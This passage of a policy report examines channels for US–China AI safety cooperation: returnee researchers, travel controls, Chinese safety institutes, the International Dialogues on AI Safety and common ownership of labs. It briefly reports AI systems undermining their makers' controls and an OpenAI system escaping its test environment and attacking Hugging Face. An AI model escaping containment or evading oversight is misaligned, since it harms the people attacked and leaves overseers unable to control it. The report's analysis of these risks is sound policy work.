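| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever affiliated with an American institution | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known careers have no record of working or studying outside China. Among those who moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen people spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them also went home. Length of stay did not predict who returned. The 80 authors with an American affiliation, most of whom are now in China, averaged 4,108 citations, more than any other group in the pool.

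The visits were often short. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with an American affiliation spent only one year in America, nine stayed for two to four years, and nine for five or more. They were spread across 65 institutions in 26 states, and no institution hosted more than three of them. Almost all the institutions were universities, hospitals or companies in other industries, and Google, which had one author, was the only frontier developer. So even the DeepSeek staff who had been to America had mostly seen academic research, and very few had seen how an American frontier lab decides whether a model is safe to release.

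These numbers may contain errors, because Chinese names often look alike in the Latin alphabet, and a catalogue that merges two people of the same name will attribute one person's career to the other. Some of the American affiliations look odd for engineers at an AI company, including Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer centre in Texas and Boston Children's Hospital. The 2025 study describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but Tech Buzz China found no American stop in his career.

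Another sign of error is in the study's figures for its Key Team, the 31 people who appear on every paper, first on all five and then on all seven. Nobody can join this group later, so its members should be more or less the same, yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10 in a year. A change in the catalogue is a more likely explanation than four core DeepSeek engineers taking foreign posts in that time. Merged identities would make the staff look more travelled, and their American alumni more eminent, than they are. The true share who never left China is therefore probably somewhat higher than 53.5 percent.

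DeepSeek may be unusual, but wider figures show a similar pattern. Tech Buzz China's China AI Atlas, an online directory of researchers at Chinese labs, reports that about 605 people earned AI doctorates in China in 2025, almost eight times as many as in 2015. About 79 percent stay in the country. Those who leave tend to return only after seven to ten years, so a low return rate among recent graduates does not mean that they have settled abroad.

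Given this delay, a researcher who came home in 2026 would have finished a doctorate between about 2016 and 2019, when few companies tested models for dangerous abilities because few models had any. Such a person's knowledge of safety practice depends more on their last job abroad than on their degree. The Atlas also counts at least five senior researchers who returned in 2025 and 2026 from employers including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. They are few compared with the 605 new doctorates, but people of that rank run teams and can decide what those teams test.

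There is better evidence on how much authority returnees gain. The Young Thousand Talents programme was a Chinese government scheme that recruited scientists under 40 from abroad. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang compared its recruits with similar Chinese scientists who had stayed overseas. The recruits were good, though as a group not quite the best of their generation. After returning, they published more than their counterparts abroad, probably because China gave them more money and larger teams. Most of the gain was in papers on which they were the last author, a position that in many sciences goes to the head of the laboratory. A returnee who leads a team can shape the habits of a dozen younger scientists who have never left China. But the study covered many fields and measured only publications, so it does not show which habits returnees passed on.

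### From skills to beliefs

These studies show that skills and contacts move with researchers, but career records cannot show whether beliefs about safety do too. OpenAlex lists where a person published, and nobody asked DeepSeek's authors what they think about the risks of their work.

Scientists who return to China may share methods with their former American colleagues without forming an epistemic community in Haas's sense, which also requires shared beliefs about causes and a common policy goal. A researcher who spends three years at an American company and then joins a lab in Shanghai will almost certainly bring back standards of validity, such as a sense of which benchmark results to trust, because she needed them every day. She may or may not have come to believe that an advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. American researchers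 disagree about these dangers too, and a person can work for years in California among colleagues who find them far-fetched. Even if she does believe the dangers are real, she may not think it her job to press for rules.

Some returnees do worry about extreme risks from AI. In 2024 *Science* published an article on those risks whose authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks. Its China-based authors included two returnees, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Ya-Qin Zhang, who earned his doctorate in Washington and later ran Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. This is weak evidence that time abroad creates concern, because people who write such articles invite colleagues they already know and who write easily in English, and returnees are more likely to fit that description. Researchers with domestic careers have also raised concerns. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy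 of Sciences, who earned his doctorate in Beijing, signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Neither Yao nor Zhang runs a frontier lab, and they are unusual in having a public voice. Haas argues that experts gain lasting influence when they enter government, but most returnees in Chinese AI, like the Microsoft alumni WireScreen counted, work in companies and universities. One important exception is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, who has chaired the expert committee on AI governance that the Chinese government set up in 2019.

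Surveys of AI researchers could test the idea if they grouped respondents by career. In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 28 years among those with a first degree from China and 76 years among those with one from the United States. The forecasts are out of date, but the gap suggests that beliefs about AI differed with early education even among people who published at the same two conferences. It is also evidence against the idea that Chinese-educated researchers need more persuading that very powerful AI is coming.

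The survey grouped people by where they had studied as undergraduates, so graduates of Chinese universities all counted as Chinese, whether they had never left, had come home or had settled in California. A proper test would compare returnees with colleagues in the same lab who had never lived abroad, and would ask both groups about specific practices, such as whether they would delay a release after a failed test. Ideally it would also question people before they left. Otherwise, any difference could just reflect the kind of person who goes abroad.

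Zegart and Johnston see the returnees as a loss to the United States, because people trained at American universities now strengthen a competitor. They recommend that America compete harder to keep them. This conflicts less than it seems to with the hope that returnees will carry safety norms home. A Chinese researcher who stays in America and keeps in touch with old classmates in Beijing can also pass norms on, perhaps more effectively, because she knows how an American lab works today.

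### Narrower contact

Both governments have made such contact harder. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Chinese agencies have begun to require leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before they travel abroad. For years, China has held the passports of some academics, officials and managers of state companies (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). The controls now also cover founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms. How senior a person must be to need approval is unclear.

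A month earlier the government had told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and had stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. Formal rules followed in a State Council regulation, in force since 1 July 2026, that bars Chinese investors from using their foreign ventures to move controlled technology abroad. *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the regulation specifically forbids doing so by relocating technical staff, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training overseas. The Jerusalem Post described the rules as aimed at moves like the one Manus made.

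This regulation applies to investors, including individuals such as start-up founders, so it does not stop a scientist from attending a conference. A company's lawyers may still read it cautiously. A Chinese founder with a subsidiary in Singapore would have to ask whether having its engineers explain a safety test to foreign colleagues counts as technical guidance. The agencies have not yet published detailed rules for reviewing foreign investments.

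The controls on leaving the country go further in one respect. Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, the commerce ministry and other departments can bar citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on technology exports in a way that may endanger the country's technological security. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced the rules in July, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in English. Bans for other offences in the same article of the regulation last between six months and three years, but the regulation gives no maximum for this one. Officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

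The lawyers Song and Guan report that officials presented the regulation mainly as a way to fill gaps in areas such as the safety of Chinese travellers and the entry of foreigners. According to Asia Times (2026), it names no industries, and Chinese commentators took the technology clause to be about batteries, solar panels and rare earths. The regulation should therefore not be treated as an AI measure, but China's list of restricted technologies has included some AI methods since 2020, and the rare-earth industry shows how far such controls can extend. In pilot schemes there, key employees must tell the Communist Party in advance if their children plan to study abroad, and may not work for similar foreign companies for three years after they leave.

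American restrictions began earlier and apply to people entering the country. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's effort to turn civilian technology to military use, and President Biden kept the rule. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Such reversals make it hard for a student to plan a five-year doctorate, and some will choose Singapore or stay in China.

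China's travel controls allow scientists to bring safety norms home, since the government wants them to return, but make it difficult to keep those norms current. Safety testing changes every few months, so the methods a researcher brought home in 2023 soon went out of date. If he needs permission for each trip, he has to decide whether a safety workshop is worth an application that could draw attention to him, and his company has to decide whether to support it. He can still read papers and join video calls, but people are less frank in them than in person.

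### Suspicion on both sides

Returnees may also be more guarded than colleagues who never left, because both China and the United States have reasons to suspect them. From 2018 to 2022 the American Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics, several of them for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Some cases collapsed, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen. In a study published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About four in ten were afraid to conduct research in the United States, and about six in ten had considered leaving. Scientists who returned to China because they feared investigation are unlikely to write often to former colleagues about their new employer's models.

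Returnees also face pressure in China. A returnee who argues that his lab should delay a model may be told that the delay is what Washington wants. The Manus case taught founders that the government sees foreign connections as a way for technology to leak out. This part of the argument is not based on a survey of returnees, and the American figures cover people who were still in the United States, so the effect of these pressures on what returnees say at work is a reasonable guess.

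Seniority probably protects some returning scientists from suspicion. Yao gave up his American citizenship for Chinese citizenship, a change announced in 2017, and has long had the government's favour, so few people would accuse him of serving foreign interests when he warns about AI. A young engineer who has just left Google has no such protection, and she is the one who knows how a particular model was trained and which tests it failed. Suspicion therefore does less harm to general statements of principle, which eminent professors can go on signing together, than to the detailed exchanges between working engineers that an incident channel or a joint test would need.

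## What can university and state-backed laboratories do that companies cannot?

An engineer who discusses a failed safety test with a foreign colleague takes a personal risk. A university or government institute can carry part of that risk by sending the invitation in its own name and making the conversation part of someone's job. Its staff win promotion by publishing, so they lose little when foreigners read their methods. It is also a useful go-between because it routinely receives foreign visitors and its senior people often advise ministries. An institute with little to sell can be franker about what a model did in a dangerous test than a company, which would be giving competitors, regulators and lawyers information to use against it.

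The main drawback is that most of these bodies do not control the models that matter. A professor in Beijing can agree with a professor in California that no AI system should copy itself without permission, but neither can stop a company's model from doing so.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese institutes also worry about different things from Chinese companies. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society describes conversations around the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, held in Shanghai. He heard that frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that the risk of losing control of an AI system was largely absent from their priorities but was gaining attention in some safety institutions. His contacts are unnamed and he met them at one conference, so this is only an impression.

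### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the InternLM family of open-weight language models and also runs OpenCompass, a platform that scores open and proprietary models on hundreds of benchmarks. Paul Triolo, who wrote about safety for the same Asia Society report, thinks the laboratory may be the most capable tester of frontier models in China because it has experience building them. Besides answers to typed questions, a thorough evaluation may need versions of the model saved during training, measurements of its internal activity, and a sense of when the test questions have leaked into the training data. People who train large models learn about all of these in their daily work.

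In July 2025 the laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign researchers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the dangers the framework covers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The framework sets early-warning indicators and, beyond them, red lines that no model should cross. It builds on the "45-degree law" of the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, which holds that an AI system's safety should improve in proportion to its abilities. A companion report tested 18 leading models against the indicators and red lines.

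A Chinese state laboratory used Inspect, a program that Britain's AI Security Institute had written and published, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The laboratory could adopt it without any negotiation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in the risks it studied and the methods it used. AI Frontiers still judged in 2025 that Chinese safety work was far less mature than American work.

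### Evaluators that also build models

A laboratory that trains its own models has a conflict of interest when it evaluates other developers' models. Triolo points out that the Shanghai laboratory is at once a developer, a government-supported institute, a commercial operation and a possible judge of its competitors. He found little public evidence that it has legal power to demand unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

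Suppose Alibaba is three months from releasing a new Qwen model and the laboratory asks to examine it. A full examination would show a competitor how Alibaba trained the model. Alibaba can refuse, and without a law nobody can overrule it. If it agrees and the laboratory finds a serious flaw, Alibaba's managers can complain that a competitor wrote the report. The laboratory can study open-weight models in depth without permission, but only after their release, when developers can no longer recall them.

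The conflict is milder than it would be for a company. The Shanghai laboratory is not on Tech Buzz China's list of ten active frontier labs, so Alibaba probably does not see it as a main rival. Competitors can also agree to test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025. However, an international agreement would need tests that a lab cannot decline.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank linked to the industry ministry, does not sell a frontier model. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), it tests companies that register for its assessments but reports most results anonymously. A foreign government reading the anonymous results would learn how Chinese models perform on average, but not which lab had failed.

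### Tsinghua and the Beijing institutes

According to Triolo, Shanghai's institutions build the systems for testing AI, while Beijing's work out which risks to test for. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, under its dean Xue Lan, works on evaluation standards and international cooperation. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies more speculative dangers, including human extinction.

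Tsinghua's influence comes mainly from its people. Academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs another Tsinghua centre, which works on international security. In 2024 President Xi praised Andrew Yao in a public letter. That summer Yao told the Shanghai conference that if humans did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated", a warning that the head of a company raising money would find hard to give.

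The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence brings Chinese and foreign experts together. At its conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, an American-based physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the subject of a national AI safety institute for China, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm. Chinese experts had been interested in the idea since Britain and the United States set up such institutes in late 2023, but the conference gave them a public occasion to support it in front of foreigners.

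### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Eight institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, on the margins of an international AI summit in Paris:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
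- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry

The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, but it is a network, not an agency. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), written days before the launch, found an English-only website and no named director. Four months later, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. The association's address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Several Chinese groups had been competing to become the national institute, and forming a network meant the government did not have to choose between them. The association's main job was to represent China abroad.

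The association has been more active since then. In July 2025 it organised the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on safety. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, publicly confirmed that the government had supported the association's creation. At the same session, the association released revised voluntary commitments for Chinese companies, which added a promise to share good practice internationally.

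In July 2026 it held a closed meeting on evaluation and standards for more than 70 people, including visitors from the United States and Britain, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). They discussed mutual recognition, under which countries would accept each other's test standards. Institutes are better placed than companies to arrange this, since few governments would accept a foreign company's certification of its own model.

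Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international body that China was planning would displace the association. Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded that body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, on 16 July 2026. Two days later the association held its closed meeting as usual. The new organisation concentrates on training and infrastructure for developing countries, so the association remains more useful for technical talks with Americans.

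### Where Americans do the same work

No single American institution resembles the Shanghai laboratory. University groups do most of the publishing and much of the talking with Chinese colleagues. For example, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities for AI safety (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists a 14-member steering committee that includes Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, as well as Xue, Yao, Zhou, Ya-Qin Zhang and Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse.

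Nonprofit evaluators do much of the independent testing. METR, in Berkeley, has examined models from several leading American labs and does not train frontier models, so it avoids the Shanghai laboratory's conflict of interest. But it too needs the companies' consent. The government's national laboratories know more about weapons than any university. The agency that oversees the American nuclear arsenal has tested Anthropic's Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI on biological risks. But a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons is poorly suited to hosting Chinese visitors. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the official testing body.

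Because of how they were founded, the American frontier labs are also further from universities than Zhipu or Moonshot is, and they now disclose less than they once did. Fudan University, summarising the 2026 AI Index, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their models or datasets, and that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. A Berkeley professor may therefore know less about how the nearest frontier lab trains its models than a Tsinghua professor learns about Chinese labs from former students.

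Yaqi Li writes in the prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that charitable foundations pay for most American participation in unofficial talks, and that the participants rarely mix with the security analysts who brief Congress. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, so their advice reaches officials more easily, but foreign partners cannot be sure whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal opinion or an official one. American academics may therefore be trusted more abroad but have less influence in Washington. Li is a recent graduate who has worked at several Chinese research institutes, and the essay is an argument, not a study. However, Singer and colleagues also found that the Chinese experts owed much of their standing to government connections.

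### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The main unofficial channel on extreme risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit. Its regular participants include Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Hinton and Russell. They have met five times since October 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the meetings to the Pugwash conferences.

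In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. AI systems also should not carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, or consistently mislead their makers about their ability to do any of these things. Later that year, in Venice, the group called AI safety a global public good and asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies.

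In Shanghai in July 2025, the group said that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' controls, whereas it had earlier described these dangers as mainly in the future. It called for red lines, with compliance verifiable worldwide. The signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, so the dialogue has reached at least a few people with ties to frontier labs.

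The Beijing statement's clearest possible effect is on the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also helped to host the Shanghai meeting. The laboratory's 2025 framework covers most of the same dangers as the statement, and the laboratory turned those dangers into indicators and tested models against them. But Western companies had by then published frameworks with similar categories, and the laboratory could have drawn on those instead.

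The effect on governments is harder to trace. The association's launch document called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds, and Yao and Xue belong to both the association and the dialogues. In April 2025 the Communist Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary mentioned unprecedented risks and the need for emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the association's experts may be influencing the leadership. However, Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, had not spoken publicly about such risks before, according to Concordia AI. The official phrase about keeping AI under human control is not evidence of influence either, since a committee chaired by Xue was using it in 2021, two years before the dialogues began.

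Chinese regulators seem to be moving towards the scientists' concerns. Graylin reported in July 2026 that they were still preoccupied with political content, but in September Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had raised the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. Neither government has gone as far as the dialogues' statements. After the September summit, Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) noted that neither side had agreed to slow anything down, and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed an American proposal for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

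Another weakness is that nobody is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a red line. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether this crossed the red line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm it did, and the scientists who drew that line have no investigators and no access to OpenAI's records.

An older, less dramatic channel may matter more to an incident hotline. Fu Ying's centre and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Two foundations fund them. In 2024 the two sides published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. Such a glossary is needed because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who receives a warning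 about an *anquan* incident could not tell from that word alone whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had stolen it.

### Nuclear laboratories in the 1990s

American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories once went much further than talks. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited the closed cities where Soviet scientists had designed nuclear weapons, and joint physics experiments began the next year. Meanwhile, the two governments were trying to better protect Russia's plutonium and highly enriched uranium, much of which sat behind weak locks and was recorded in paper ledgers. They made slow progress, partly because Moscow did not want American officials inside sensitive sites.

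In April 1994 the US Department of Energy let its laboratories deal directly with Russian institutes. The laboratories signed small contracts with the institutes and paid as the work was done. Russian specialists did much of the design and installation of the security systems, which combined fences and cameras with computerised inventories and detectors that sounded an alarm if someone carried nuclear material through a gate. The work began with demonstrations, including one at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, so that Russian officials could see a working system before anyone asked to enter a more secret building. The department later merged this programme with the slower official one.

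Congress's auditors reported that by February 2001 the combined effort had installed complete or partial systems to protect 192 of the 603 tons of material thought to need them. Russia was still keeping the Americans out of more than 100 of the 252 buildings involved. The cooperation outlasted several political crises, but Russia ended most of it after the break over Crimea in 2014.

The programme supports the idea that technical people can make progress where diplomats are stuck, and that a small demonstration is a good start. It is an imperfect model for AI for four reasons:

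- The Russian institutes held the plutonium themselves, while Tsinghua has no custody of DeepSeek's models. For most of the leading models, the equivalent partners would be companies.
- Russian institutes were desperately short of money and the Americans paid them. Leading Chinese labs do not need American wages.
- A better lock on a uranium store does not improve a bomb, but a method that reveals what a model can do may help its developer to make it more capable.
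- The United States and Russia were not racing each other at the time.

University and state-backed laboratories in the two countries could begin with work that neither side considers secret, such as testing the same old open-weight model for biological knowledge and comparing results. Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

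### The Entity List

Working with the Beijing academy is harder for Americans because the Commerce Department put it on its Entity List in March 2025, two months after listing Zhipu. Sending a listed organisation American technology requires a licence, which officials usually refuse. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit itself, and the academy is a founding member of the association.

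The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers points out that its exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI and that it is bound to discourage contact. Published research falls outside the rules, so an American can present a paper to the academy's staff. An evaluator who wants to send them unpublished test code, or explain on a call how to get around a model's safeguards, needs to ask a lawyer first, and many universities would advise against it. Like the suspicion of returnees, the listing hinders joint tests more than general statements.

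The security case for the listings is serious. The Commerce Department said it listed Zhipu and the academy because they were helping to modernise China's military, the academy by developing large models and chips for defence. According to Singer and colleagues, American officials also worry that cooperation on safety would improve abilities with military uses. That worry is reasonable, because a developer can use a good test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack to learn what to improve. Chinese institutes pass technology on to companies, as the academy appears to have done with Zhipu. Another member of the association, the China Center for Information Industry Development, says part of its work serves the military industry.

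Graylin's contacts in Shanghai most often asked for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists, which they presented as an easy gesture for Washington. Sceptics reply that it would give away real capability in return for goodwill. Graylin suggests removing a few non-sensitive firms on conditions that the United States could check. Some of his contacts also argued that labs short of chips do less safety testing than they should. This may be true, but companies that want more chips have an interest in saying so.

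The United States could permit the contact without lifting the ban on chips. In 2020 the Commerce Department let American companies share certain technology with Huawei, which was on its Entity List, when both were helping to write technical standards. It extended this exception to other listed organisations in 2022. The exception would probably cover meeting to draft a common test for dangerous abilities, but not jointly running that test on an unreleased model.

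## Do shared investors make labs more cautious?

An investor who owns part of two rival labs gains less when one beats the other, and so has less reason to want either to cut corners on safety. Many investors in both countries now own shares in several labs, but few can tell a lab what to do. Hardly any hold large stakes in both American and Chinese start-ups, and rules limit where Americans may invest.

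### Common ownership

*Characteristics Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms choose their products, uses the economic term "common ownership" for cases where large investors hold significant stakes in several firms and the firms try to maximise their shareholders' total returns instead of their own separate profits. Competitors with the same owners have less to gain by taking customers from each other, so they may produce less or charge more, which usually hurts customers. But if the competition itself is dangerous, a weaker incentive to win could benefit everyone else.

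*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell and colleagues, describes how competition can lead companies to neglect safety. A company that shifts spending from safety to speed improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut safety too. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

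Suppose labs A and B are competing for a prize worth V, such as the profits from being first with a new ability. If A cuts its safety work, its chance of winning rises by 0.1 and B's falls by 0.1. An investor who owns a share *a* of A and a share *b* of B gains, on average, 0.1V × *a* on one holding and loses 0.1V × *b* on the other. The net gain is 0.1V(*a* − *b*), which is zero when the stakes are equal.

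The cut also makes an accident more likely. Suppose it adds 0.02 to the chance of a disaster that would turn customers and governments against AI in general and cost each lab $200 billion. The expected loss is $4 billion per lab. With a prize of $100 billion, the investor's position is as follows.

| Share of A | Share of B | Gain from the race | Loss from accident risk | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
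| 10% | 0% | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| 10% | 5% | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 10% | 10% | $0 | $0.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |

With these numbers, the investor opposes the cut once its share of B is more than about 43 percent of its share of A. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Without the accident, an owner with equal stakes does not care whether A cuts its safety work, and any shared accident cost makes that owner oppose the cut.

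Shared investors consider an accident only as far as it hurts their own holdings, so they don't account for harm to people who own no AI shares. Common ownership could even weaken safety work. If customers prefer safer models, a lab invests in safety partly to win customers from its rivals, and an investor who also owns shares in those rivals gains less when it succeeds. *Characteristics Design* similarly finds that common ownership may raise or lower output and welfare once firms can choose what kind of product to offer.

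A third lab changes the result too. Suppose the investor owns 10 percent each of A and B but nothing of C. If A and B keep up their safety work while C cuts its own, and C's chance of winning rises by 0.1 at their expense, the investor loses $1 billion. An American fund with shares in every American lab would be in this position if C were Chinese. It would have a strong interest in an American lab winning but little interest in which one.

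The problem is most serious when the investor's shares carry no votes. Suppose A's founder owns 10 percent of A, nothing of B, and controls every decision. The founder gains $0.6 billion from the cut and so makes it. The investor with equal stakes loses $0.8 billion and can only complain, sell or refuse to provide more money. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop analysed this in 2000 by separating an investor's financial interest in a firm from its control over that firm. Managers consider an investor's other holdings only to the extent that the investor can influence the managers.

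### Evidence from other industries

Economists disagree about whether common ownership changes how firms behave. In the best-known study, published in 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that US airlines' fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Part of their evidence came from BlackRock's purchase of another large asset manager in 2009, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares.

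In 2022 Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data and found that the link between common ownership and ticket prices came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned or controlled the airlines. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson similarly found that breakfast cereal prices fitted companies that maximise their own profits better than companies that take account of their shareholders' other holdings.

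Drug development is a closer parallel to AI because firms race to be first and most projects fail. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor found that venture investors with stakes in competing drug start-ups held back projects and withheld money at whichever start-up was behind. Unlike a fund that owns 3 percent of an airline, these investors often sat on the boards and decided whether to fund the next stage.

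Together, the studies suggest that shared ownership matters when the investor also has some control, but may do little otherwise. The drug study also suggests that an investor in two AI labs would slow the weaker one but not the leader. That would still reduce the number of labs in the race, which may help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry's resources among more labs shifts them towards speed.

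Investors in AI have so far done the opposite. They have paid for more labs to enter the race and to stay in it.

### Who owns the Chinese start-ups

Tencent, which trains its own Hunyuan models, has invested in all five leading Chinese start-ups, either directly or through other vehicles. Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, has invested in three, and the venture firm HongShan holds shares in four.

These figures come from WireScreen, which traced the shareholdings as they stood on 6 August 2026. It started with the public register of each start-up's Chinese operating company. Where a shareholder was a fund or partnership, WireScreen looked up its owners, and continued until it reached people, companies or government bodies. For example, if a city government owns 40 percent of a fund that owns 10 percent of a start-up, the city's share by this method is 4 percent.

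The method doesn't capture shares held in foreign holding companies. Most of the five start-ups originally had one, usually in the Cayman Islands, where foreign and venture investors held their shares. A holding company's shareholder register becomes public only if the company lists on a stock exchange. The percentages for DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore describe the Chinese company and may differ from each founder's share of the whole group.

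| Company | Founder's position | Government holding | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% of the Hangzhou company | 0.28% | Yes, reportedly without votes | No |
| Moonshot | 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1% | Yes | Yes, size unconfirmed |
| StepFun | Unclear since a conversion in April 2026 | Present, size unclear | Yes | No |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of shares; 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure given | Yes | 12.6% |
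| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders who act together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua | Yes | Yes |

WireScreen found that 18 government bodies indirectly own a combined 18.1 percent of Moonshot. The company looks entirely private on paper because its 13 direct shareholders are its founder, Tencent, and various funds, partnerships and individuals. The national pension fund has the largest government stake, at 7.4 percent, followed by the finance bureau of Shenzhen with 2.7 percent. The city government of Yangzhou has 1 percent.

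The state ownership figures for Moonshot and Zhipu were calculated differently, so they don't show that the state owns more of Moonshot. Zhipu's 4.9 percent comes from its listing prospectus, while Moonshot's 18.1 percent comes from tracing every fund back to its investors. The same tracing would probably give a higher number for Zhipu. MiniMax's figures are more reliable because its parent company is listed in Hong Kong and has to publish the whole group's register.

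DeepSeek has the most concentrated ownership. Liang Wenfeng holds an 81.6 percent economic interest and reportedly kept voting control after the June 2026 funding round. The commercial investors accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell them for five years. They reportedly included Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which invested through a partnership that Liang manages. A national AI fund with a 0.28 percent stake is reportedly the only outside investor with a vote. The fund cannot outvote Liang, but it may be entitled to information that the other investors do not get.

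The formula shows why Tencent's investments probably do little to restrain its own lab. Tencent owns all of Hunyuan and only a small part of each start-up, so it keeps nearly all the gain when Hunyuan beats one of them. Alibaba is in a similar position with its 12.6 percent stake in MiniMax. If Qwen's chance of winning a prize worth V rises by 10 percentage points at MiniMax's expense, Alibaba gains 0.1V(1 − 0.126), or 87 percent of what it would gain without the investment.

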